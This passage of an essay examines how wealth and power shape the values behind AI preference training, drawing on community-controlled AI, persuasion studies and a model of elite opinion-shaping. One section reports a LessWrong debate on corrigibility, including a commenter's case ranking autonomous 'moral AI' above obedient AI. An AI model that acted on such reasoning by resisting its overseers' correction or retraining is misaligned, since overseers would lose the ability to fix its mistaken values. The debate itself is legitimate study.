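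A defender can add that preference training already gives people unequal influence, since some supply far more of the data than others. Equal rules can also produce unequal results. In the conference example from Stanford's slides, senior reviewers know how to bid for the best papers, so treating all bids alike gives junior reviewers worse papers.

People with equal votes could also choose unequal weights, much as voters can choose to tax the rich at a higher rate. That would answer the objection better than having a developer set the weights alone, because the developer could also change them back without asking the people they were meant to help.

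## Redistributing control over AI and over the conditions in which values form

A government or community could take control of AI systems from the developer, instead of relying on the developer to give some people extra votes. It could also change the conditions in which people form their values, for example by limiting how much of the press one person can own.

Either kind of redistribution could succeed without the other. If the factory town took control of its own chatbot after the owner's campaign, 70 of its 100 adults might still want the anti-union answer. If the campaign had failed, a company using ordinary RLHF could have built a chatbot that favoured the union, even though the town had no control over it.

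### Communities, governments and workers in control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, makes most of the decisions about its own speech technology. It wanted a program to transcribe decades of archived recordings, so in 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud. In ten days they recorded more than 300 hours of speech, enough to train the program.

The broadcaster Te Hiku belongs collectively to five local iwi, or tribes, and its board decides who may use the recordings. Its licence describes it as the guardian of the data, not the owner, and permits only uses that benefit Māori. The speakers contributed their voices, and taxpayers covered much of the cost. In 2019 the New Zealand government granted the project about NZ$13 million over seven years.

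Te Hiku therefore depends on a government that could stop paying. It also can't prevent others from building similar tools. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recogniser, partly on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku had no say. Transcribing speech raises fewer disputes about values than giving advice does. The board has not had to decide what a chatbot should tell people about marriage or unions.

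A community that wants a chatbot can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and train it further on its own raters' comparisons of responses. This costs far less than pretraining a model, and the original developer cannot withdraw the copy. But the community inherits the developer's choice of training text, and the factory's owner can download and adapt the same model.

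Governments can also pay for a model. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model built with public money. Researchers at those institutions made most of the decisions about it. Public ownership made the model available to everyone, but it did not give the Swiss public direct control over how the model behaves.

Employees sometimes have a veto over technology at work. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its staff's elected works council to introduce a system that can monitor them, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides can't agree. A works council in the factory could block software that scored workers on their attitude to the union, but it would have no power over the chatbot they use at home.

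Some advocates of free markets also want to avoid a single source of values for AI. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, calls one all-purpose morality for every AI the biggest danger. It recommends policies that secure the greatest possible diversity of models, and it wants AI systems in fields such as surgery to follow their profession's ethical code. But, like competition between employers, this diversity would make little difference on questions where all the models' owners have the same interest.

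### Decolonial proposals

Other writers trace unequal control of AI to colonial rule, and use the word *coloniality* for the patterns of power that survived when the colonies became independent. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) identifies AI applications that continue these patterns. To change the field, it proposes that researchers examine the assumptions behind their technical work, that institutions used to teaching poorer countries learn from them instead ("reverse tutelage"), and that people affected by AI in different places build political communities with one another.

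Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (2026), apply this criticism to alignment. They argue that developers treat preferences as neutral data even though historical inequalities shaped both people's preferences and whose preferences developers recorded. One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automated risk assessment disproportionately targeted immigrant families. Another is outsourced work in Kenya, where contractors earned less than $2 an hour reading disturbing text so that AI systems would produce less of it. The workers bore the psychological risk while companies elsewhere received most of the profit.

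Zhang and Lu also criticise attempts to include more cultures by treating "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as if each had a single set of preferences. A well-paid software engineer and a content moderator in the same country may have little in common. Zhang and Lu's alternative, Relational Pluriversal Alignment, has three commitments. People most at risk of harm from AI should have a meaningful part in deciding and contesting what it does. Developers should consider people's positions, such as their working conditions and dependence on a platform, rather than fixed identities. Alignment should draw on solidarity between people in different places who face similar risks, rather than on adding up preferences.

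In the factory town, this would give workers influence, whatever they now think about unions, because the owner can dismiss them. Nobody would then have to judge which opinions the campaign distorted. But Ruth is vulnerable too, and she would use her influence to recommend obedience. Zhang and Lu don't specify whether vulnerable people should get a vote, a veto or only a hearing, or what should happen when they disagree. They present their framework "less as a design blueprint and more as a critical lens". Te Hiku's licence answers more of these practical questions, for one language and one kind of technology.

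### Participation without power

People can take part in building an AI system without gaining any control over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who solves a CAPTCHA to prove they are human may be doing unpaid work for a company by labelling images, without meaningful consent. In consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project and then make the decisions themselves. Justice requires a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that in such a partnership the community helps decide whether to build the model at all.

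Sloane and colleagues call it "participation-washing" when an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They cite urban planning, where cities have made public workshops a condition of approval and experts have sometimes ignored what residents said. The policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made a similar point in 1969 with her ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, with consultation only halfway up. The public-input exercises that AI companies have run count as consultation, because no company had to follow the results.

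*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues that participation can empower people but that companies can also co-opt it, so one should ask who mainly benefits. Five of its six authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so researchers inside the industry recognise this danger. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) reports similar concerns that participation may benefit researchers more than participants, and notes that some industry projects have used algorithms in place of the people they were supposed to involve. It also studies the people who organise participation, who exercise power through their decisions about how to run a project.

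Companies seldom go beyond consultation, and one reason is economic. Software is profitable because serving another million users costs little, whereas each new partnership with a community takes staff, time and trust. Sloane and colleagues argue that companies would have to budget for these partnerships separately, and they doubt that a profit-driven firm can build truly just products.

Consultation can still be useful. It can reveal that a chatbot gives bad advice about benefits, even if the people consulted can't order a change. Sloane and colleagues accept consultation when organisers design it for a particular place and listen to the right people, and they want companies to ask for consent and pay those whose work improves a model. A simple test of whether power has moved is whether participants can refuse. Te Hiku's board can refuse to share its recordings with a company, but the adults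 who voted on principles for Anthropic's experimental model could not have prevented its release.

### Limiting one-sided influence

Before the owner's campaign, 58 of the town's 100 adults supported the union, and 56 of those supporters were workers. The union keeps its majority only if the campaign converts at most 7 of these workers. The table uses the same training assumptions as before, with a weak drift penalty (β = 0.1).

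| Workers converted | Support in the town | Reward gap | Pro-union answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
| 7 | 51% | +0.04 | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 14 | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 28 | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

The campaign converted 28 workers, so a rule that made it a quarter as effective would have preserved the majority. Giving workers extra weight afterwards could not restore that majority. But the rule has to be in force before the campaign succeeds. If it arrives later, the town gets fairer debates from then on, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the opinions people hold in the meantime.

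One option is to restrict what employers may do. In 2024 the US labour board ruled that employers could not force staff to attend anti-union meetings, a practice it had allowed since 1948. Another is to limit who may own the media. In 2004 the US Congress barred any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39% of households. A national cap would not affect an owner who bought a town's only newspaper, so the town would need a rule about local ownership. Even then, the town's newspapers might depend on its factory for advertising.

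Restrictions can also suppress accurate information, such as whatever the 14 converts who were not misled had learned about the factory.

Paying for a reply avoids this problem. Suppose messages for the union add to the log-odds that a worker supports it, and messages against it subtract from them. The campaign reduced support among workers from 70% to 35%, a fall of 1.47 in log-odds. The union can lose at most 7 supporters, a fall of 0.39. So its supporters would need a reply nearly three-quarters as strong as the campaign, which would be expensive for people on factory wages.

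Vouchers could provide the money. Since 2017 Seattle has given eligible residents four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates for city office. A property tax pays for the vouchers, and residents may not sell them. The scheme gives poor residents money to donate, but fewer than one in ten eligible residents have used their vouchers in a typical election. It also doesn't limit outside spending. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group that was campaigning in the city council elections, although most of the group's candidates lost.

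The media scholars Robert McChesney and John Nichols have proposed a similar voucher for news, which would let every American adult direct $200 a year to a nonprofit news organisation. Vouchers like these equalise people's ability to fund opinions, but people spend them according to the opinions they already have. After the owner's campaign, most people in the town might give theirs to a newspaper that opposed the union.

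### Spreading wealth and computing power

Media rules would do nothing about an owner who promotes agreeable workers or has dismissed organisers for thirty years. Workers with savings, or with other employers nearby, could risk disagreeing with him. In *The valley is getting wider and deeper*, published by Africa Is a Country, the researcher Scott Timcke argues that extreme inequality gives a few people great influence over governments and leaves many others with none. He therefore wants AI ethics to prioritise redistributing wealth. He expects little from voluntary ethical codes, because companies owe their shareholders profits.

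Timcke also discusses data unions, which would bargain with companies over payment for their members' data, and campaigns for communities to control data about themselves. He sees value in both but warns that they could reinforce the treatment of data as something to sell, which gives companies a reason to watch people. If the factory's workers sold records of their conversations through a data union, each would earn a little money, and the buyer might learn which arguments persuade them.

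Redistributing power can change what people want even when nobody tries to persuade them. In 1993 India reserved a third of village council leaderships for women and rotated the reserved seats among villages, in many places at random. Lori Beaman and colleagues reported in 2012 that the gap in ambition between adolescent girls and boys was about a third smaller in villages where a woman had led the council for two terms than in villages that had never had a reserved seat. In a village led by a woman, Ruth's daughter might want more from life even if nobody there disputed her mother's views.

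Someone who valued the old roles could object that the Indian state had used its power to shape girls' ambitions. In a sense it had, since any rule about who may hold power influences what people come to value, as does having no rule. But a defender only has to show that the new conditions depend less on the wishes of a single group, not that they are neutral. Girls who have seen both men and women lead have seen more options than girls who have seen only men lead.

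Computing power may become another source of influence, because people could use it to run AI systems that serve their own purposes. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power behind a future model, to use, sell or donate. The right to sell could undo the redistribution. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people soon sold theirs, and managers and a few investors gained control of many companies. Forbidding sales would prevent this, but a poor family might need rent money more than computing time. The company running the data centres could also decide which models people may use on them.

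### Power first, benevolence second

An argument on LessWrong, made under Zack M. Davis's post *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, puts the distribution of power ahead of AI systems' values. A corrigible AI lets its creators correct and retrain it. Davis wants Anthropic to emphasize corrigibility more, because an AI that acted on its own moral judgment might have learned the wrong morality.

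A commenter replied that presidents, generals and rich people would control a corrigible AI, and ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

1. People have a relatively equal share of power.
2. Moral AI systems control a good part of the future.
3. AI systems obey the corporations, governments and rich individuals who own them, and most other people fare badly.
4. AI kills everyone by accident.
5. The future contains suffering on an enormous scale.

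The commenter argued that powerful people still need everyone else as workers and soldiers, and that once AI can replace both, ordinary people will depend on charity. Some optimists think charity would be enough, since even 1% of an immensely rich elite's wealth could support everybody in comfort. The commenter answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that a huge gap in power would produce more domination than charity.

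Davis pointed out that states already support people they don't need, including welfare recipients and prisoners, and that this generosity would become cheaper as wealth grew. Another participant suggested that democracy explains this support, because voters want a safety net for themselves and feel some sympathy for others. If so, the generosity comes partly from ordinary people's votes, which supports the commenter's case.

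Others disputed the ranking. One thought most people have more empathy than sadism, so a ruler for whom everything was easy would probably be kind, though someone replied that people who reach power aren't typical. Another thought the ranking put too much weight on the corrupting effect of power. They said that people also misjudge strategy and may go collectively mad under AI-driven manipulation, and that a small group might be more rational than humanity as a whole and coordinate more easily. A third feared that obedient AI would itself lead to the worst outcome, because rulers with absolute power tend to become cruel.

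Davis mainly replied that people would need to be able to correct an AI's mistaken beliefs before it acted on them. For example, a developer might accidentally train an AI to think that human sexuality was immoral. The commenter answered that a corrigible AI must not manipulate the people correcting it, and that defining manipulation may be as hard as defining morality. Davis accepted this for extremely powerful AI but not for current systems, which can follow a simple rule against interfering with their own retraining.

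Another reason to put equal power first is that nobody can guarantee a moral AI will keep its values, and people with no power over it could not make it change course. But the commenter called an equal distribution a miracle and did not say how to bring it about. Equal power also would not undo earlier influence on people's values. If each of the factory town's 100 adults had an equally powerful AI after the campaign, 70 of them could use theirs against the union.

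### How many people should share power

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, tries to model the benefits and drawbacks of spreading power. It imagines a future in which powerful people divide the resources of space. A few are altruists who want to use distant galaxies for the good of all kinds of beings. About as many are rivals who want those galaxies for an incompatible purpose. Most care only about what happens nearby. A very few are destroyers, any one of whom would ruin everything.

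If the three rare types make up proportions *p*, *q* and *d* of the population, and *N* people chosen at random hold power, the expected share of the possible value that they achieve is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}\Big[(1-d)^N-(1-p-q-d)^N\Big]$$

With one altruist and one rival in every 10,000 people, this gives:

| People holding power | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
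| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Sharing power more widely helps at first because it makes the group likely to include an altruist. After that, adding people mostly raises the risk of including a destroyer. A single destroyer could succeed only if nobody else could stop them, which Forethought thinks is fairly unlikely. Other people's AI systems might detect or defend against an attack, but every serious weapon would need a defence.

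A wider spread of power also makes it easier to pay for what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls moral public goods, things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on ending factory farming a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. Nobody would pay alone, but if 10,000 people agreed to give a dollar each, each would get something they value at $10 for $1. With fewer than 1,000 people, the agreement would not be worth making.

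People who hold power together can also challenge one another's views, whereas a dictator may hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects that going from one ruler to between ten and a hundred would bring most of this benefit, provided they talk to one another.

Combining these models, Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and a million people should hold power. This estimate leaves out fairness, and Forethought thinks including it would probably raise the best number. The figures depend heavily on guesses about how common each type of person is. They support preventing a small group from seizing power more strongly than they support reducing ordinary inequality of wealth.

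The model also assumes that the people in power differ as much as randomly chosen humans do. Forethought worries that this assumption fails mainly for small groups, but if the argument about wealth and power is right, a much larger group could have similar values because the same employers, schools and media influenced its members. Adding people would then add less moral diversity than the model predicts, unless the conditions in which they form their values also became more varied.

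### Who carries it out

Taking control from a large company requires an organisation strong enough to overrule it, usually a state, and that organisation may keep the control for itself. In Hungary in 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. A state that owned the main AI systems could influence people's values more thoroughly than any factory owner could.

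Leaving control where it is doesn't avoid this danger, because somebody already has it. Governments can also redistribute control without taking it themselves. Seattle raises the money for its vouchers, but officials don't choose which candidates get it. India's government reserved the leadership of some village councils for women, but villagers still elected the leaders. Rules like these give officials less discretion than ownership does, though a government could rewrite them.

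Giving power to communities carries a different risk, because communities have elites too. If the factory town formed a committee to write its chatbot's specification, the owner, who sponsors the football club and employs most of the committee's members, might easily become its chair. In Ruth's district, a council of husbands and ministers could adapt an open-weight model to tell wives to obey, and call the result local values. Timcke similarly warns against decentralising regulation because it could weaken national governments, many of them democratic, that can restrain companies.

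An experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads suggests that local participation is a limited remedy. Benjamin Olken reported in 2007 that auditing every project instead of 4% of them reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the work made little difference on average, partly because local elites could take control of the process.

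The experiment concerned theft, which auditors can measure, and a committee's bias would be harder to detect. But outsiders can enforce some conditions on local control of AI without deciding what a community should value. They could require secret ballots, so that the owner could not see how his employees voted, and a published specification, so that people could object to it. They could also protect each person's right to use another system. Ruth's district could then write its own rules for a chatbot, and her daughter could ask a different chatbot about college.

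## How far wealth and power shape what people value

Redistributing influence over values is worth the effort only if wealth and power give people as much influence as the argument assumes. In the hypothetical factory example, the owner's campaign converted half of the union's supporters. Economists have measured how much real broadcasters, governments and donors change people's minds, and most of their estimates are smaller.

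They often report a persuasion rate, which is the share of people whom a message brings round, out of those who receive it and would not otherwise have agreed. If a message reaches an extra share Δe of a population, and raises the share who hold the view by Δy from a starting level of y₀, the rate is

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta e\,(1-y_0)}$$

In the factory, 24 of the 80 workers opposed a union before the campaign and 52 opposed it afterwards. If every worker heard the owner's case, the persuasion rate was 50% (0.35/0.70).

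### Television and social media feeds

Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996, with political coverage to the right of the other main US television news. Cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and signed deals with Fox at different times, so one town might get the channel years before its neighbour. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used these accidents of timing to compare 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained the channel than in otherwise similar towns. There was no such difference between these towns in elections before Fox News existed.

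That came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that was decided by a few hundred votes in Florida. The channel persuaded 3% to 8% of viewers who were not already Republicans by a broad measure of its audience, and 11% to 28% by a measure that counts only people who watched for at least half an hour in a week. DellaVigna and Kaplan had found no effect in an earlier draft, perhaps only because a change this small is easy to miss.

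People can change how they vote without changing their values. Part of the effect came from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in districts that leaned Democratic, who may have already held the same values. But Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate elections, although the channel gave most of the candidates little coverage. Some viewers therefore seem to have moved towards the party, not just towards George W. Bush. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as Hayek would have expected.

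Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the rough size of the effect with different data and found that it grew between 2000 and 2008, as the channel gained viewers and moved further right. They also estimated that the channel would have attracted the most viewers by being much more centrist. Whoever set its slant therefore either wanted something besides a large audience or misjudged what viewers wanted.

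Social media companies have a different kind of influence, because their algorithms determine which posts people see and in what order. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The switch had no detectable effect on those users' political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why such a result could be misleading. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. Switching the algorithm off made no difference, as in the Meta study. But among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points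 more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. It also moved them 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional media. This led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. An influence can therefore outlast its source, and an experiment that only removes the source would not detect it. These people took new positions on the news, but their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

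Elon Musk may not have been responsible. He bought X in 2022, but earlier research had found that its algorithm favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016.

### Textbooks and a course for judges

Students have less choice over their textbooks than television viewers have over what they watch. China's provinces introduced a new high school politics curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students who started high school a year apart in the same province could study from entirely different textbooks. The government said openly that it wanted the curriculum to form a "correct worldview" in students.

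In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had studied the old textbooks and others the new ones. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought China was more democratic, and were warier of unrestrained markets and unrestrained democracy. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The median persuasion rate across all the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them.

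Two findings make it less likely that the students were repeating what they thought they ought to say. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not rise, and their support for protecting the environment, which the government had wanted to increase, fell slightly but not significantly. The government also did not significantly change students' sense of national identity. Students who had used the new books were less likely to own stocks and bonds, but no less active in politics.

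Much of what changed was students' beliefs rather than their values. A student could come to think that officials take few bribes while valuing honesty as much as before. Wariness of unrestrained democracy is closer to a value. Peking University's students are also unusual. They are better than most at learning textbook material, which would make the effect larger, but they have a reputation for being critical of the government, which would make it smaller.

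American businesses also paid for lessons, but for a much smaller and more powerful group, federal judges. From 1976 to 1998, Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center ran a two-week economics course for them at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families welcome. Corporations and conservative foundations supplied much of the money. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, heavily emphasizing antitrust law, which limits monopolies. Ten paid within weeks and the last a little later. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, although one regular instructor said Manne confined the liberals to uncontroversial topics.

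In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) followed judges' decisions before and after the course, comparing each judge with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The year a judge attended was partly luck, because the course was usually full and took judges in order of application. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random. After attending, appeal judges were about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

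The judges seem to have learned what the course taught, rather than simply becoming more conservative. Their votes in cases unrelated to economics hardly changed. Their sentences rose less for drug offences than for other crimes, and Friedman, who taught on the course, wanted to legalise drugs. They learned both facts, such as how a rule changes people's behaviour, and a value, that judges should aim for economic efficiency. The effect on regulation is less certain than its size suggests. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already changing in the three years before they attended, and Ash and colleagues cannot fully rule out that judges signed up because they were becoming more conservative.

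Companies that disliked labour and environmental regulation gained from these votes. The results on antitrust, which Manne had stressed to his donors, were mixed and mostly too imprecise to show an effect, partly because there were only about 100 cases. Longer prison sentences had no obvious benefit for the donors. Ash and colleagues cautiously estimate a persuasion rate of 9% in economic cases, but persuading a few hundred judges changes the law for everyone. An even smaller group of developers' employees writes the specifications for AI systems.

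### Land titles for squatters

In 1981 about 1,800 poor families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires. They thought the state owned it, but it was made up of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to buy out the owners and give the land to the occupants. Eight owners accepted the compensation and five went to court, where four of the cases were still unresolved two decades later. Some families got legal title to their homes while their neighbours did not, because of decisions by landowners who knew nothing about them.

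Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, used a 2003 survey to study 313 households that had arrived before the owners made these decisions. The survey asked whether people can succeed on their own or need the support of a large group, whether money is important for happiness, whether hard work pays, and whether one can trust others. On an index of answers favourable to a market economy, families without land titles scored 78% as high as the general population of Buenos Aires, and families with titles scored 98% as high. The 2007 version, *The Formation of Beliefs*, reports differences in the same direction.

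A change in what these families owned changed their answers without anyone trying to persuade them, which fits Bowles's view that economic institutions affect values without propaganda. Di Tella and colleagues could not establish how this happened. Families with a title may have learned from experience that effort pays, since nobody could now take away a room they had built, or they may have found it comfortable to believe that people deserve what they have. Thinking money is important for happiness is close to a value, but the answer about hard work is a belief that may have been accurate for both groups.

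In Buenos Aires, giving poor people property made their views more like everyone else's. This complicates the case for redistributing wealth to help poor people resist the values of the rich.

### Who gained

| Study | What mainly changed | Did the owner or funder gain? |
|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Kaplan | Votes, partly through turnout | The party that the channel favoured gained votes, but the channel probably lost viewers by being so partisan |
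| Gauthier and colleagues | Opinions on current issues | X gained more engaged users; any political gain to its owner is uncertain |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Beliefs about government, and some values | Probably, since students trusted officials more |
| Ash and colleagues | Official decisions, from a mixture of beliefs and values | Yes on labour and environmental regulation, but not clearly on antitrust |
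| Di Tella and colleagues | Beliefs about success, and some values | The former landowners got compensation, but nothing from the change in beliefs |

The argument's third premise was that people who influence values tend to spread norms that protect their own position, and that many others adopt those norms. The studies of the Chinese textbooks and the judges' course fit this premise best. The other studies support only the weaker claim that owners and institutions affect what people think.

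These methods also can't measure influences that reached everybody, because each study compares people in one society who received slightly different influences. If every school, newspaper and employer in the United States had taught that private property is sacred, comparing towns with and without Fox News would not show the effect of that teaching. Gramsci's hegemony is mostly this kind of influence. The total effect of wealth and power could therefore be much larger than these estimates, but for the same reason nobody has a good measure of it.

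Persuasion far weaker than the factory owner's can still matter. The table shows the results, rounded to whole people, of applying several persuasion rates to the 56 workers who supported a union, with the same weak drift penalty (β = 0.1).

| Persuasion rate | Workers converted | Support in the town | Pro-union answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, the median for the Chinese textbooks | 4 | 54% | 83% |
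| 20%, which over a quarter of the textbook results exceed | 11 | 47% | 23% |
| 28%, the highest estimate for Fox News | 16 | 42% | 4% |
| 50%, the owner's campaign | 28 | 30% | 0.02% |

Without any campaign, 96% of the chatbot's answers would be pro-union. With a persuasion rate of 8%, the union keeps its majority and the chatbot still usually favours it. At 20%, the union loses its majority and the chatbot no longer usually favours it, but only because the town was closely divided to begin with. If 80 of its 100 adults had supported a union, a campaign with a 20% persuasion rate would have left a clear majority in favour.

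### Complying without agreeing

Some sociologists think the rich don't need to influence what other people value. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued that the ideas of a ruling class have mainly influenced that class itself. In medieval Europe, for example, Christian teaching on marriage and legitimate birth helped landowning families keep their estates together. Peasants heard much less of this teaching, because the Church had no efficient way to reach them, and many kept beliefs of their own.

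By the twentieth century, schools and broadcasters could reach almost everyone. But Abercrombie, Hill and Turner thought that the ruling class by then had a less coherent set of ideas to spread and less need to spread them, partly because large companies had replaced many family businesses. Surveys of British workers found plenty of dissent from the values that were supposed to keep them obedient. The three sociologists thought workers obeyed mostly because they needed their wages, whatever they thought of the owner. Marx had called this the dull compulsion of economic relations.

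Michael Mann reached a similar view in 1970 after reviewing surveys from Britain and the United States. Working-class people often agreed with conventional values when a question was abstract but disagreed when it concerned their own lives. For example, a worker might say that anyone can get ahead by working hard, but also that the bosses at his own factory look after themselves. Mann concluded that liberal democracies hold together partly because most people lack a consistent set of values and accept their position for practical reasons.

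James C. Scott's *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) gives more detailed evidence from a Malaysian rice-growing village where he lived in the late 1970s. Richer farmers had begun to hire combine harvesters, and poor families lost the harvest work they had relied on. The poor were polite to these farmers in public but called them stingy in private, and some stole small amounts of rice. Groups of women who planted rice by hand tried delaying the work for farmers who had used the machines. Anyone who recorded only the public behaviour would have concluded that the poor accepted their position.

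Scott later distinguished a thick version of false consciousness, in which people at the bottom believe in the values that justify their position, from a thin version, in which they only think their position is inevitable. He rejected the thick version and found the thin one more plausible, though he doubted it too. Yet the poor villagers he studied did accept some of the values of the rich. They accused the rich of failing in generosity, a duty that rich families had themselves invoked to justify their standing.

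This doesn't rule out the later findings on television and textbooks, which used much better methods for isolating a cause than any available in 1980. But it suggests that obedience is poor evidence that power has shaped people's values. If workers who want a union keep quiet to protect their jobs, the third premise is wrong about them, but an AI system that learned from their behaviour would still favour the owner. The remedy would then be different, and a developer could correct much of the problem by asking these workers in confidence what they want, without idealising them or giving them extra weight.

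### Whether disadvantaged people defend the system most

The social psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people have a psychological need to see their society as fair. They called this system justification. People find it distressing to live under arrangements they think are unjust and cannot change, and believing the arrangements are fair relieves that distress. If this is right, disadvantaged people may come to accept values that work against them even if nobody promotes those values.

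In 2003 Jost and colleagues argued that the people who suffer most from a system can have the strongest need to justify it, because they have the most distress to relieve. In American surveys, they found that low-income people were more likely than high-income people to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard. Low-income Latinos were also more likely than richer ones to think that the government is run for the benefit of all.

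These findings have not held up well. In 2013 Mark Brandt tested the stronger claim on three large collections of surveys, two American and one international, with 151,794 respondents. He compared how much people trusted institutions such as the government across differences in income, education, race and other kinds of status. In most comparisons, low-status people saw the system as less legitimate than high-status people did, or there was practically no difference. The predicted pattern also did not reliably appear in more unequal countries, where the need to justify the system should have been greater. In 2020 Brandt and colleagues reported new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries, in which people who placed themselves higher in society again saw it as more legitimate.

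Defenders of the theory reply that it is mainly about a need everyone has, and that they expect disadvantaged people to defend the system most only in special circumstances. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Trust in government is also an imperfect measure, since someone can distrust politicians and still think it right that the rich are rich.

The argument about wealth and power doesn't need the stronger claim. The factory's owner benefits if workers object to him less than they would have without his influence, even if they admire him no more than the managers do. Comparing poor people with rich people cannot show whether his influence has this effect. But Brandt's results do count against the assumption that poor people's answers are the most distorted in a survey, because on average poor people still say they are less satisfied with the system than others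 are.

### What elites would do if persuasion were cheap

All this evidence comes from a time when changing many people's minds was slow and expensive. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what people in power would aim for if AI made it cheap. The paper does not test whether AI can persuade anyone.

In the simplest version, a single elite governs and must choose between two policies, 0 and 1, in each period. Which one it wants depends on circumstances, and it wants policy 1 with probability π. It needs the support of at least half the public. Public support for policy 1 starts each period at *p*, and the elite can move it to *p′* at a cost *c* that rises ever more steeply with the distance. Opinion then stays where the elite leaves it. The elite's best prospects, *V*, when circumstances are *s*, are

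$$V_s(p)=\max_{p'}\Big\{u(p',s)-c(p'-p)+\gamma\big[\pi V_1(p')+(1-\pi)V_0(p')\big]\Big\}$$

Here *u* is what it gains this period, which is *H* if it gets the policy it wants and zero otherwise. The factor γ is how much it cares about the next period compared with this one.

Kunievsky proves that such an elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, and that once opinion reaches 50%, it stays there. A divided public is useful to the elite because it may want the opposite policy later, and then only a few people will need to change their minds.

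Suppose the elite values two periods equally, *H* is 1, and moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². In the first period, 60% of people already support the policy the elite wants, so it could do nothing. But there is an even chance that it will want the other policy in the second period, and bringing support down to 50% would then cost 0.25. The elite does better by spending about 0.03 now to reduce its own majority to 57%, which cuts the possible later cost to 0.11.

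If support were 75%, the elite would leave it alone because moving it would cost too much. If AI cut the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the elite would lower support to 67%. Cheaper persuasion therefore widens the range of support levels at which the elite would intervene. Kunievsky also argues that cheaper persuasion makes the elite move opinion further in a single step, but the proof holds the value of future periods fixed, although cheaper persuasion would change that value too. In the example that began at 60%, the elite would still stop at 57%, because the costs of moving opinion now and later would fall in the same proportion.

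The results change when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is now a danger to whoever governs, because the rival can win it over just as easily. Each elite therefore has a reason to push opinion just past the point where the rival would find it worth reversing. With the costs above, it is worth spending up to 1 on persuasion, enough to shift opinion by 20 points, so an elite could protect its policy by raising support to 70%. Kunievsky calls this a semi-lock. At a quarter of the cost, the rival could afford a shift of 40 points, and the elite would need 90% support. If persuasion became cheaper still, no majority would be safe, and in Kunievsky's simulations both elites go back to keeping the public divided.

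Competition between elites can produce either broad agreement or an even split, depending on how much persuasion costs. In both cases, people hold their opinions because those opinions suited whoever was in power.

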